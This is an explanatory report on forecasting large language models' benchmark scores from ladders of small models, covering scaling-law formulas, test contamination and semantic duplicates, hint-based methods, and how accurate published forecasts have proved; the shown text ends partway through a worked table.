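# Predicting large models' benchmark scores from small models when training data overlaps the test

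## What is forecast, and what counts as overlap

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it by running it over trillions of words and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the pieces that actually come next get higher probabilities. Before training a large model, they usually train a series of small ones, called a scaling ladder, using the same recipe. They then extrapolate from the small models' test scores to estimate the score of the large one, called the target model. The extrapolation can mislead when the training data overlaps with the test, because a high score may then come from test questions copied in the training data, from real skill, or from a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

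The main reason to forecast scores is to save money. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained sixteen small models to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models took 1.3% of the computation used to train the larger one. Commercial models require a bigger investment. The main training run of Beam, Reflection AI's first openly released model, took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once.

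A developer has to set the budget before it knows how capable the model will be. It also needs to arrange security and testing for a dangerous model before the model exists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as a reason to forecast abilities before training, and OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's score on a programming test before training had finished.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

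Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, this is about 6 × N × D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N.

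Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, and only those count in the formula. Training it on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, between five and six times as much as Chinchilla.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Some papers call it log-perplexity. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one that gave it one tenth every time would have a loss of 2.3.

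Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, and in their fit ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Forecasters now commonly add a constant to the formula:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C.
- E is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- A is a positive constant that sets how far above E the curve lies.
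- α is a positive exponent that sets how fast the gap to E closes.

OpenAI and Reflection AI both write the formula as aC^b + c with a negative b, which is the same curve. The constant E can be understood as the unpredictability of text, since even a perfect predictor could not always know the next word. Hoffmann and colleagues say it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. In practice, E is estimated by fitting the curve, and nobody has an independent measurement to check it against.

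As an invented example, suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.15, and a run of 10^21 FLOP ends at a loss of 2.7. The gap to E is then 1.0, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. The formula gives a loss of 2.41 at 10^22 FLOP, 2.20 at 10^23 and 2.05 at 10^24, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Compute is the only input to this formula, so every model in the ladder has to follow the same recipe. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but divided it differently between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Reflection AI keeps the ratio of tokens to active parameters and the models' proportions constant across sizes.

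Reflection AI also matched the number of times each model goes over the same data. Beam's final run repeated some datasets many times. A small model trained briefly on the full datasets would have gone over most documents only once, so Reflection AI cut the datasets down in proportion. This also matters for leaked test questions, because a model that goes over a dataset ten times also goes over any test question in it ten times.

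Forecasts can extrapolate far beyond the compute used to train the small models. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Delphi, a ladder of increasingly large models built by Held and the Marin Community, stops at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the largest run used to check its forecasts took 333 times as much compute.

### Why a test score does not behave like loss

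Few people outside a laboratory care about loss as such. They want to know the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a score has limits that loss does not have. On a multiple-choice test with four options a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, and no model can get more than 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, build both limits into their formula. They rescale accuracy so that chance counts as zero, and they leave out any irreducible term, on the assumption that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. (They concede that mislabelled or ambiguous questions put the real ceiling a little lower, and offer a version that allows for it.)

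Between those limits the curve tends to be S-shaped, with a flat stretch at the bottom that comes largely from how tests are scored. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20%, a large improvement in loss, and still score nothing on the question because a wrong option has a probability of 30%. Problems with several steps have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently, solves 3% of five-step problems, and raising its accuracy to 90% per step brings that to 59%.

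The question format also matters. Bhagia and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a model a multiple-choice question. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer, and it works even for small models. The second lists all the options in the question and asks for a letter, which models can't manage until they have several billion parameters. Every model in their ladder was smaller than that, so scores on the letter format would have been mostly at chance.

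When small models all score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters work around the flat part of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues fit their curve only to runs that score at least five points above chance. OpenAI kept only the programming problems that each of its small models had solved at least once. These workarounds fail on many tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18.

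### From copied questions to textbooks

Training data can overlap with a test more or less closely. Suppose a mathematics benchmark contains this question: "One tap fills a tank in 6 hours, another fills it in 3. How long do both take together? (A) 1.5 hours (B) 2 hours (C) 4.5 hours (D) 9 hours." The answer is B. The table lists types of overlap from closest to loosest.

| Overlap | What the training data contains |
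|---|---|
| Exact item | The tap question itself, perhaps on a web page that reprints the benchmark with its answers |
| Semantic duplicate | "Ines paints a fence in 6 hours, Karl in 3. How long do they need together?" with the answer, 2 hours |
| Practice in the format | "A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed? (A) 50 km/h (B) 75 km/h (C) 100 km/h (D) 300 km/h. Answer: B" |
| Material on the subject | A textbook chapter on fractions, ratios and rates |

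Test-item contamination is the presence of exact test items in training data, and it happens by accident even at careful laboratories. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and left that benchmark out of its results. For the school and professional exams, it scored GPT-4 with and without the questions that appeared in its training data, and reported the lower score.

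A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in other words, so a search for matching strings will usually miss it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

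Their definition is broad, though, covering any training item that would teach a model enough to solve the test item, including a more general problem with the same solution. A worked lesson on combined rates might then count as a duplicate of the tap question, which makes duplicates hard to distinguish from ordinary teaching material. The narrower definition (the same problem in other words) is easier to apply, but it misses some text that reveals the answer just as surely.

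Training data has domain overlap with a benchmark when it shares the benchmark's format, subject or skill but repeats none of its questions. Developers often include such data deliberately. OpenAI added part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to GPT-4's training data, and reported this alongside the model's 92% score on the GSM-8K test set. In forecasting research, Krajewski and colleagues also took a tenth of their training tokens from a dataset of mathematical reasoning, and GSM-8K was one of the benchmarks whose scores they set out to predict.

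### Inflated scores and real gains

How overlap affects a score depends on what the model learned from it. A model that has memorised "B" as the answer to the tap question gets it right but may be no better at rate problems, while a model trained on the textbook chapter may get it right because it has learned how to solve them.

Two terms keep these apart. The clean score is the score that a model would get had it never seen the test items or their duplicates. Inflation is the observed score minus the clean score. The gap between a result and its forecast then splits in two:

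observed − forecast = (observed − clean) + (clean − forecast)

Suppose the forecast from a ladder of small models without overlap is 60%, and the target model scores 75%. An outsider can't tell how much of the 15-point gap comes from leaked test questions. If they account for nearly all of it, the clean score might be 62%, in which case the inflation is 13 points and the forecast was off by only 2. If the developer instead added a lot of mathematics to the target's training data but no test questions, the clean score is 75%, so there is no inflation and the forecast was off by 15 points.

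A forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. If the ladder and the target share the same leaked questions, the forecaster may correctly predict a score of 75% for a model whose clean score is 62%. This agreement is evidence about the recipe, but it does not show whether the score measures the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a related 2024 finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on the tested task can make performance look more predictable.

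Measuring the clean score requires retraining the model on cleaned data, and for a large model the forecast was meant to make such a training run unnecessary. The usual substitute is a control benchmark, a test of the same ability whose questions are believed to be absent from the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 85% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half whose duplicates were left out of training. Accuracy on a control test of detective stories did not change. Training on texts that were similar to the puzzles but not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score.

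That gain seems confined to one benchmark, but the model scored only 28% on the control, where guessing gives about 24%, so the control might be too hard for the model to show a modest improvement. By contrast, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items also raised the score on the programming control benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model probably gained some real programming skill as well.

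So the line between inflation and ability is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Format practice can also complicate forecasts, because a small model that learns to reply with a letter may jump well above chance without learning any new mathematics. By the definition above, this isn't inflation, since the model has seen no test item. One could even argue that the later score is more accurate, because the model could already do some of the sums and lacked only the means to give the answer. Either way, a forecaster who mistakes the jump for growth in mathematical ability will extrapolate the wrong trend.

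The difference matters in practice when a developer ties its precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a safety framework requires added safeguards or a halt. For example, a framework might require a developer to secure a model against theft once the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without help. Leaked test questions can make a model appear to have crossed a threshold when it has not, so the developer takes precautions it does not need. Domain data that the forecast left out can raise a model's ability past the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

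## Fitting a forecast from a ladder of small models

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer chooses a quantity to predict, trains a ladder of small models, picks a type of curve, fits it to the small models' results and reads off its value at the target model's size. Each of these choices can shift the forecast by several percentage points, and researchers disagree about some of them.

### Choosing a quantity and building the ladder

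Developers want to know a large model's accuracy, but accuracy may show no trend among small models. Task loss, the loss measured on the correct answers, usually starts to change at smaller model sizes. Forecasting from task loss requires a second curve to convert it into accuracy, and that curve adds its own error. Forecasters can also predict the average score over many tests, because errors on single tests partly cancel out. An average is less useful to a safety team worried about one particular ability.

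Next, the developer has to choose the small models' sizes and how long to train them. Bhagia and colleagues used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal, meaning it gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Training on more than that is called overtraining, and developers do it on purpose because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The target model with 7 billion parameters was trained on roughly 570 tokens per parameter, and the one with 13 billion on roughly 380.

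A ladder needs fewer runs if all its models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the curve can then take compute as its only input. But a forecaster cannot measure the effect of overtraining from such a ladder, so forecasting a target with a different ratio requires runs at several ratios.

The ladder also needs enough compute. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of that used to train the 7-billion-parameter target, the relative error of the MMLU forecast rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally improved the forecast more than training the small ones for longer.

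Some tests are noisier than others, and a forecaster can check this before training the target model. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much results varied across the last ten checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of their largest ladder model. Tests whose task loss varied more tended to have larger errors when the team converted loss into accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82.

### Choosing a curve and fitting it

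A curve with more adjustable constants can fit the small models more closely but may predict larger models less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues compared a two-constant curve with a six-constant curve that allows for a bend. The six-constant curve fitted the small models better, but its average error on larger models was 2.5 percentage points, against 2.0 for the two-constant curve. This is weak evidence for preferring the simpler curve, because each curve did better on six of the twelve tests. The six-constant curve's average error was higher mainly because of a few large misses, including one of 8 points on GSM-8K.

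A program fits a curve by searching for the constants that bring it closest to the measured results, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the two. For one of their formulas, Krajewski and colleagues used a variant that gives large gaps less weight, so that one odd run does not pull the curve towards it.

Forecasters also process the data before fitting. For their accuracy curve, Bhagia and colleagues smoothed the results over neighbouring checkpoints, dropped the first tenth of each run and added an artificial point at which zero loss gives perfect accuracy. The extra point prevents an absurd fit when the ladder models are too weak or noisy, but it also makes part of the curve's upper end an assumption.

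To estimate how far off a forecast might be, researchers fit the curve without the largest models and then compare its predictions with those models' actual scores. They report the error in different ways. If the forecast is 63% and the model scores 60%, the absolute error is 3 percentage points and the relative error is 5%. Some papers calculate relative error on the share of wrong answers instead. In this example, the forecast share is 37% and the actual share is 40%, so the relative error is 7.5%.

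### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues predict accuracy in a single step:

−log Q = A / C^α

- Q is accuracy, with guessing rescaled to zero on multiple-choice tests.
- C is training compute.
- A and α are positive constants, fitted separately for each test.

Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a rescaled accuracy of 20%, and α is 0.15. The formula then gives 32% at 10^21 FLOP, 45% at 10^22 and 56% at 10^23. On a test with four options, the four rescaled accuracies correspond to ordinary scores of 40%, 49%, 58% and 67%.

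The team fitted this curve to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, all at 20 tokens per parameter. They then tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve tests, or 4.7% in relative terms, and ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM-8K.

For models with other ratios of tokens to parameters, they replace compute with the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

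−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

They checked this version on runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and on all runs at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. The average error was 1.8 points.

Fitting a direct curve requires only the ladder models' scores. This is convenient for tests where the model writes a program, because a problem may have many correct programs and it is unclear which one's loss to measure. The main weakness of the evidence is that these results extrapolate only 6.7-fold, while a developer who spends 1% of the budget on the ladder has to extrapolate at least a hundredfold.

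### Going through task loss

Most other forecasters use two curves. In the version by Bhagia and colleagues, the first predicts task loss from the model's size and its training tokens:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns task loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Task loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, so that long answers do not count for more than short ones. The constants a, b, k and L₀ set the height, position and steepness of the S. For MMLU, the fitted values are a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. They give an accuracy of 26% when the loss is very high, which is about what guessing gives, and 96% when the loss is zero. A fall in loss from 0.75 to 0.70 raises accuracy from 52% to 56%, so an error of 0.05 in the first curve's predicted loss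 would shift the final forecast by about 4 points in that range.

The second curve can be fitted to far more data than the first, because every checkpoint provides a pair of loss and accuracy values. Sixteen models yielded about 1,400 pairs, and for each test the pairs tended to fall on a single curve regardless of model size.

Combining the two curves gave an average error of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter target and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter one, but the errors varied widely between tests. The forecasts were off by less than 1 point on MMLU and by about 2 points or less on three other tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, they were off by 10 and 11 points. These forecasts extrapolated much further than the test of the direct curve did, since the targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. For a third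 target, with 32 billion parameters and almost 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model, the errors grew, but the forecasts for three tests were still within 3 points.

Task loss ignores the wrong options, although a model's answer depends on how it rates every option. Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that includes the wrong options, but it gave larger errors on average. Its values lie very close together. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they differ by less than 0.05 between guessing and 83% accuracy.

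Loss on ordinary web text worked surprisingly well in place of task loss, with average errors of about 2 and 3 points. The team still recommends task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least random noise. They also suspect that the web text may cover the same subjects as some of the tests, in which case web-text loss might work less well for a test on an unfamiliar subject.

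Studies disagree on whether two curves are better than one. In the data of Krajewski and colleagues, two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct curve. They attribute the larger misses to the second curve amplifying errors in the first. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens.

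The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain this. The failed one-step curve had seven constants and only sixteen final scores to fit, whereas the successful one had two constants and many more runs. The failed curve was also extrapolated much further. Neither result shows how well a simple one-step curve would do in a 100-fold extrapolation.

Forecasting an average is easier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from the loss on general web text and predict the average share of wrong answers over 17 tests:

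L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here M is the number of training tokens per parameter. It changes how far the loss lies above E at a given compute, but it does not change the exponent η, which sets how fast that gap closes. In the second formula, the error rate approaches ε when the loss is high and falls as the loss falls. The other letters are constants to fit.

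A forecast fitted to six small models predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a relative error of 0.05%. The larger model used about 20 times as much compute as the six combined. For a smaller but heavily overtrained model, the relative error was 3.6%.

The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six models out of the second fit, the error rose to 10.6%. On individual tests, it ranged from 5% to 26% with the same training data, and reached about 80% on HellaSwag with two other datasets. They also chose the 17 tests because a 154-million-parameter model already scored at least 10 points above chance on each. This excludes the tests that are hardest to forecast, although they report that adding tests with near-chance scores does not invalidate their results.

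### Using models that other developers have trained

A forecaster who cannot afford a ladder can use models that others have already released. These differ in their data and methods, so the same amount of compute may produce quite different scores. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deals with this by assuming that a small number of underlying abilities determine a model's scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A simple law of this kind has two parts:

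S = θ·log C + ν

Acc = σ(w·S + b)

S denotes the abilities, and θ and ν are constants for each model family. The weights w and the constant b are specific to the test, and σ is a sigmoid that ranges from zero to one. Researchers can estimate the abilities from models' scores on several standard tests, so every released model helps fit the curve for a new test.

Using about 100 public models, Ruan found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve and can be predicted from smaller models. Scores on simpler tests also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The assumption about efficiency fails if one family has seen a test's questions in training, because its score on that test will be higher than its other abilities would suggest, and efficiency cannot account for the difference.

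*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Held made the forecast for Delphi, the ladder introduced earlier. Held used Delphi's own models to fit the curve from compute to loss. Nearly all of those models scored close to zero on the test, so Held used stronger models from other developers to fit the curve from loss to accuracy. A developer training beyond the level of any public model has no stronger models to use. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the procedure, they found that small errors in predicted loss led to large errors in predicted accuracy.

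Two other approaches don't fit one curve to a whole test. One groups the test's questions by how performance on them improves as models grow, and its developers report a mean error of 1.36% for a model with 70 billion parameters. The other, NeuNeu, is a neural network that learns to forecast from records of earlier training runs. Its developers report a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted S-shaped curve.

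### When small models score near zero

Guessing gets almost no GSM-8K problems right, because the model has to write out a number. Every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solves between 0.5% and 2% of the problems. Many different S-shaped curves fit these scores closely, and they can give almost any value at 10^23 FLOP. Predicting task loss first, then accuracy from that loss, does not solve this by itself, because the second curve is still fitted to the same near-zero scores. On Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a two-step forecast from small models alone stayed close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

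One remedy is to let each small model try a problem many times and record how often it succeeds, but this takes a great deal of compute when success is rare. Bhagia and colleagues tried another on the version of MMLU where the model must reply with a letter. They fitted the second curve to each target's own early checkpoints and came within half a point of its final score. Reaching those checkpoints took about half of the smaller target's training compute and a quarter of the larger one's, so the method cannot help decide whether to start a run.

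Snell and colleagues proposed a different method in 2024, which van Adrichem and colleagues summarise. They fine-tune the models of a family (train them a little further) on varying amounts of data from the tested task, and fit a curve that includes the amount of data as an input. Setting that amount to zero gives a forecast for a model without the extra training. The method deliberately creates the overlap that forecasters normally try to avoid. If the original training data already contains practice material for the task, even a model with no fine-tuning has trained on some of that material.

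Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by giving the models hints, without changing the models themselves. They give hints in three ways, each with a number H that sets how much help the model receives. Suppose the worked solution to the earlier tap question reads: "The first tap fills one sixth of the tank per hour. The second fills one third. Together they fill one half per hour."

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of the solution. At H = 0.5 it sees roughly the first half of the text and has to continue from there.
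- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words blanked out at random. At H = 0.5 half of the words are missing.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each word of the answer. Language models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. This method adds H times the teacher's logit to the small model's own.

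The worked solutions stop before the final answer, so the model cannot copy it. Setting H to zero gives the original test. With masking at H = 0.5, every Delphi model of 9 × 10^18 FLOP or more scores above 7%, which is high enough to show a trend.

A single formula then covers both compute and hints:

Acc(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

F is the floor for models that can do almost nothing, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much compute and hints help, and β₃ shifts the curve sideways. In this formula, raising H by one has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, that factor would be a thousand. After fitting the six constants to the small models at all hint levels, the forecaster enters the target model's compute and sets H to zero.

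The main test was to forecast the GSM-8K score of the Delphi model trained with 10^23 FLOP, which actually scored 25.9%. Logit mixing gave a forecast within 3 points of that score, using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the worked solution. Across nine forecasts from ladders of different lengths, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

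The standard curve, fitted to accuracy without hints, forecasts too low in the paper's abstract and too high in the caption of its first figure because the two describe fits to different sets of models. In the abstract, fitting models up to 10^20 FLOP gives a forecast 13 points too low, and fitting models up to 10^22 FLOP gives one 12 points too low. The figure's curve uses only the three smallest models, all with at most about 1/5,600 of the target's compute. Their scores are so close to zero that tiny differences decide whether the curve stays flat or rises steeply.

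Masking and truncation need no teacher, and van Adrichem and colleagues average the forecasts from the two. They tested this on Delphi and four families of released models, using GSM-8K, the AIME mathematics competition and the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. Across all families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 with the standard curve. In the most extreme case, the standard curve predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off. These comparisons exclude families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero on the original test, so they cover the situation the method was designed for.

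A hint is useful only if it helps a stronger model more than a weaker one, at least over some of its range. As a check, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the hints with a rule that gives the correct answer with probability H. All models that score zero without help then improve by the same amount, so the results don't show which of them is closer to solving the problems.

The 3-point result also depends on averaging over repeated runs. For most sizes, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. With one run per size, the average forecasting error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. On the Qwen2.5 models, logit mixing made some smaller models score higher than larger ones, because the teacher had more influence where the small model's predictions were less certain. If test questions have leaked, a model might complete a published solution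 it has memorised from the first few words, and truncation would then make it look closer to solving such problems than it is.

### Which methods need shared training data

Fitting a curve to a ladder, in one step or two, assumes that the target model is trained on the same data mixture as the ladder. Bhagia and colleagues used one mixture for both. Gadre and colleagues limit their claim that average scores are predictable to models with the same training data. Krajewski and colleagues found that the same type of curve still worked on eight tests with a second dataset, but they had to refit its constants.

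The joint law for compute and hints also assumes that models in a family differ only in size. Delphi is the only family van Adrichem and colleagues tested that is known to meet this condition, and they cannot tell how much of the error on the other families comes from differences in training. Ruan's method is the exception, because it allows each family its own efficiency.

Even when the main mixture is the same, the target may go through training stages that the ladder models do not. Bhagia and colleagues scored their targets before annealing, a later training stage, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later steps, such as training a model to follow instructions, can change its accuracy. Their reported errors therefore apply to models partway through development, and a developer forecasting the released model's score has to account for the remaining stages separately.

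## How accurate the forecasts have proved

The fairest way to check a forecast is to train the larger model and compare its results with the forecast. Forecasts of loss are usually accurate. Forecasts of single benchmark scores range from less than one percentage point off to too inaccurate to be useful, even when no test questions have leaked into the training data.

### Loss

In Delphi, the Marin team fitted its scaling law to 81 runs and then trained seven larger models: three with 10^21 FLOP, three with 10^22 and one with 10^23. According to *Meta Models*, the team's forecasts missed the final loss by 0.018 on average. Because loss is a logarithm, this is an error of about 2% in the typical probability of the next token.

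The largest run used roughly 300 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. *Meta Models* gives a factor of 333. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how researchers estimate scaling laws, reports a slightly higher compute budget for the largest fitted models, which would make the factor about 275.

The team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a description published with one of the models, reports an error of less than 0.2%. For a loss between 2 and 3, that is at most 0.006, well below the average of 0.018. Either the team forecast the six smaller runs less accurately, or the two figures are based on different measures of loss.

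The choice of method matters even for loss. The standard formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed by 0.149 on average, about eight times as much as the team's own law. *Meta Models* also used TabPFN, a general-purpose program that predicts missing values in tables of numbers, to correct the standard formula. This reduced the average error to 0.009, but the error was 0.032 for the largest run, compared with 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP. The test was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

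A second public test, on the Marin Hero Run, is incomplete. The model has about 535 billion parameters, with 23 billion active per token. The team's official scaling law, extrapolated from four smaller runs, predicted the loss at 14 checkpoints with an average error of 0.058. A TabPFN forecast that also used five early measurements from the Hero Run had an average error of 0.022. All 14 checkpoints came from the first 15% of training, and by 24 September 2026 the public log listed the run as crashed. The TabPFN forecast gave a 90% range of 1.85 to 2.46 for the finished model's loss, which is too wide to be much use in planning.

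### How often scores follow a trend

Lourie and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on benchmark scores. They took the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had given their models, and compared each test's scores with the models' validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. They counted a test as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as:

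y = a·e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Eighteen of the 46 tests (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

The 39% is a rough figure. Lourie and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might sort the tests differently. They also judged only how well a curve describes existing models, without forecasting any larger ones. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the result as evidence that only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably, but Lourie and colleagues did not measure that, and a curve that fits small models closely may still predict a larger one's score poorly.

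The trend can also depend on which text the forecaster uses to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, which also contains program code. Lourie and colleagues compared the two groups on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. Both groups fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, because they scored higher despite a worse loss.

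On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the ranking of the training datasets reversed when the validation text changed. RedPajama looked better when the team measured loss on C4, and C4 looked better when the team measured loss on code. Both comparisons used the same CoQA scores, and only the losses differed. The likely reason is that the RedPajama models had trained on more code and so predicted it better, which didn't help them much on CoQA. A forecaster who uses one training mixture and one validation text avoids this problem, but can't assume that a curve fitted on one mixture will hold for another.

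The details of a test matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tests that both Gadre's team and Magnusson's team had used, and highlight three on which the trends differed:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in Magnusson's models but changed direction in Gadre's. Gadre's team had used a version with fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and a trend appeared.
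- On MMLU, scores rose in both sets of models, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.

Lourie and colleagues excluded another test, SocialIQA, from their analysis because one version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct, an error that no choice of curve can fix.

The claim by Krajewski and colleagues that accuracy follows a law in compute conflicts with these findings less than it seems to. Their curve is S-shaped, and they fit it only to runs clearly above chance. Lourie and colleagues classify tests with an S-shaped trend as irregular, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The same test could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. Krajewski and colleagues also predict from compute, while Lourie and colleagues predict from validation loss.

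The remaining disagreement is about tests where scores fall, change direction or scatter. A curve that only rises cannot forecast these patterns, and the twelve tests in Krajewski and colleagues' study are too few to show how common they are. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues, as Lourie and colleagues do, that no single type of curve fits every test, but the two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent support. A forecaster should therefore plot the ladder's results for a given test before trusting any curve.

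*Meta Models* tests forecasts for larger models that were not used in the fit. TabPFN was given the benchmark scores of models with up to 530 million parameters and forecast the scores of models with 750 million and 1 billion, trained on the same 25 datasets. Its forecast of the average score over ten tests was off by 1.6 points. Errors on single tests ranged from 0.5 points on MMLU to 5.5 on BoolQ. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the forecast average was 2.4 points too low, even though they were less than twice the size of the largest model in TabPFN's data. This was probably because most of them scored higher than any model in that data.

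### Why wrong answers make accuracy hard to forecast

A multiple-choice score depends on how a model rates the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this weakens the link between compute and accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model gives the text of the correct answer a log-probability. This is the quantity that improves most steadily with compute.
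2. Taking the exponential turns it into an ordinary probability. This keeps the models in the same order.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share. The wrong answers enter the calculation here.
4. The model's choice is the option with the largest share, and it scores one point if that option is correct and zero otherwise.

Invented figures for the tap question show what can happen. The correct answer is B, 2 hours.

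| Model | A: 1.5 hours | B: 2 hours | C: 4.5 hours | D: 9 hours | B's share | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | B |
| Medium | 1% | 6% | 8% | 1% | 38% | C |
| Large | 1% | 30% | 10% | 1% | 71% | B |

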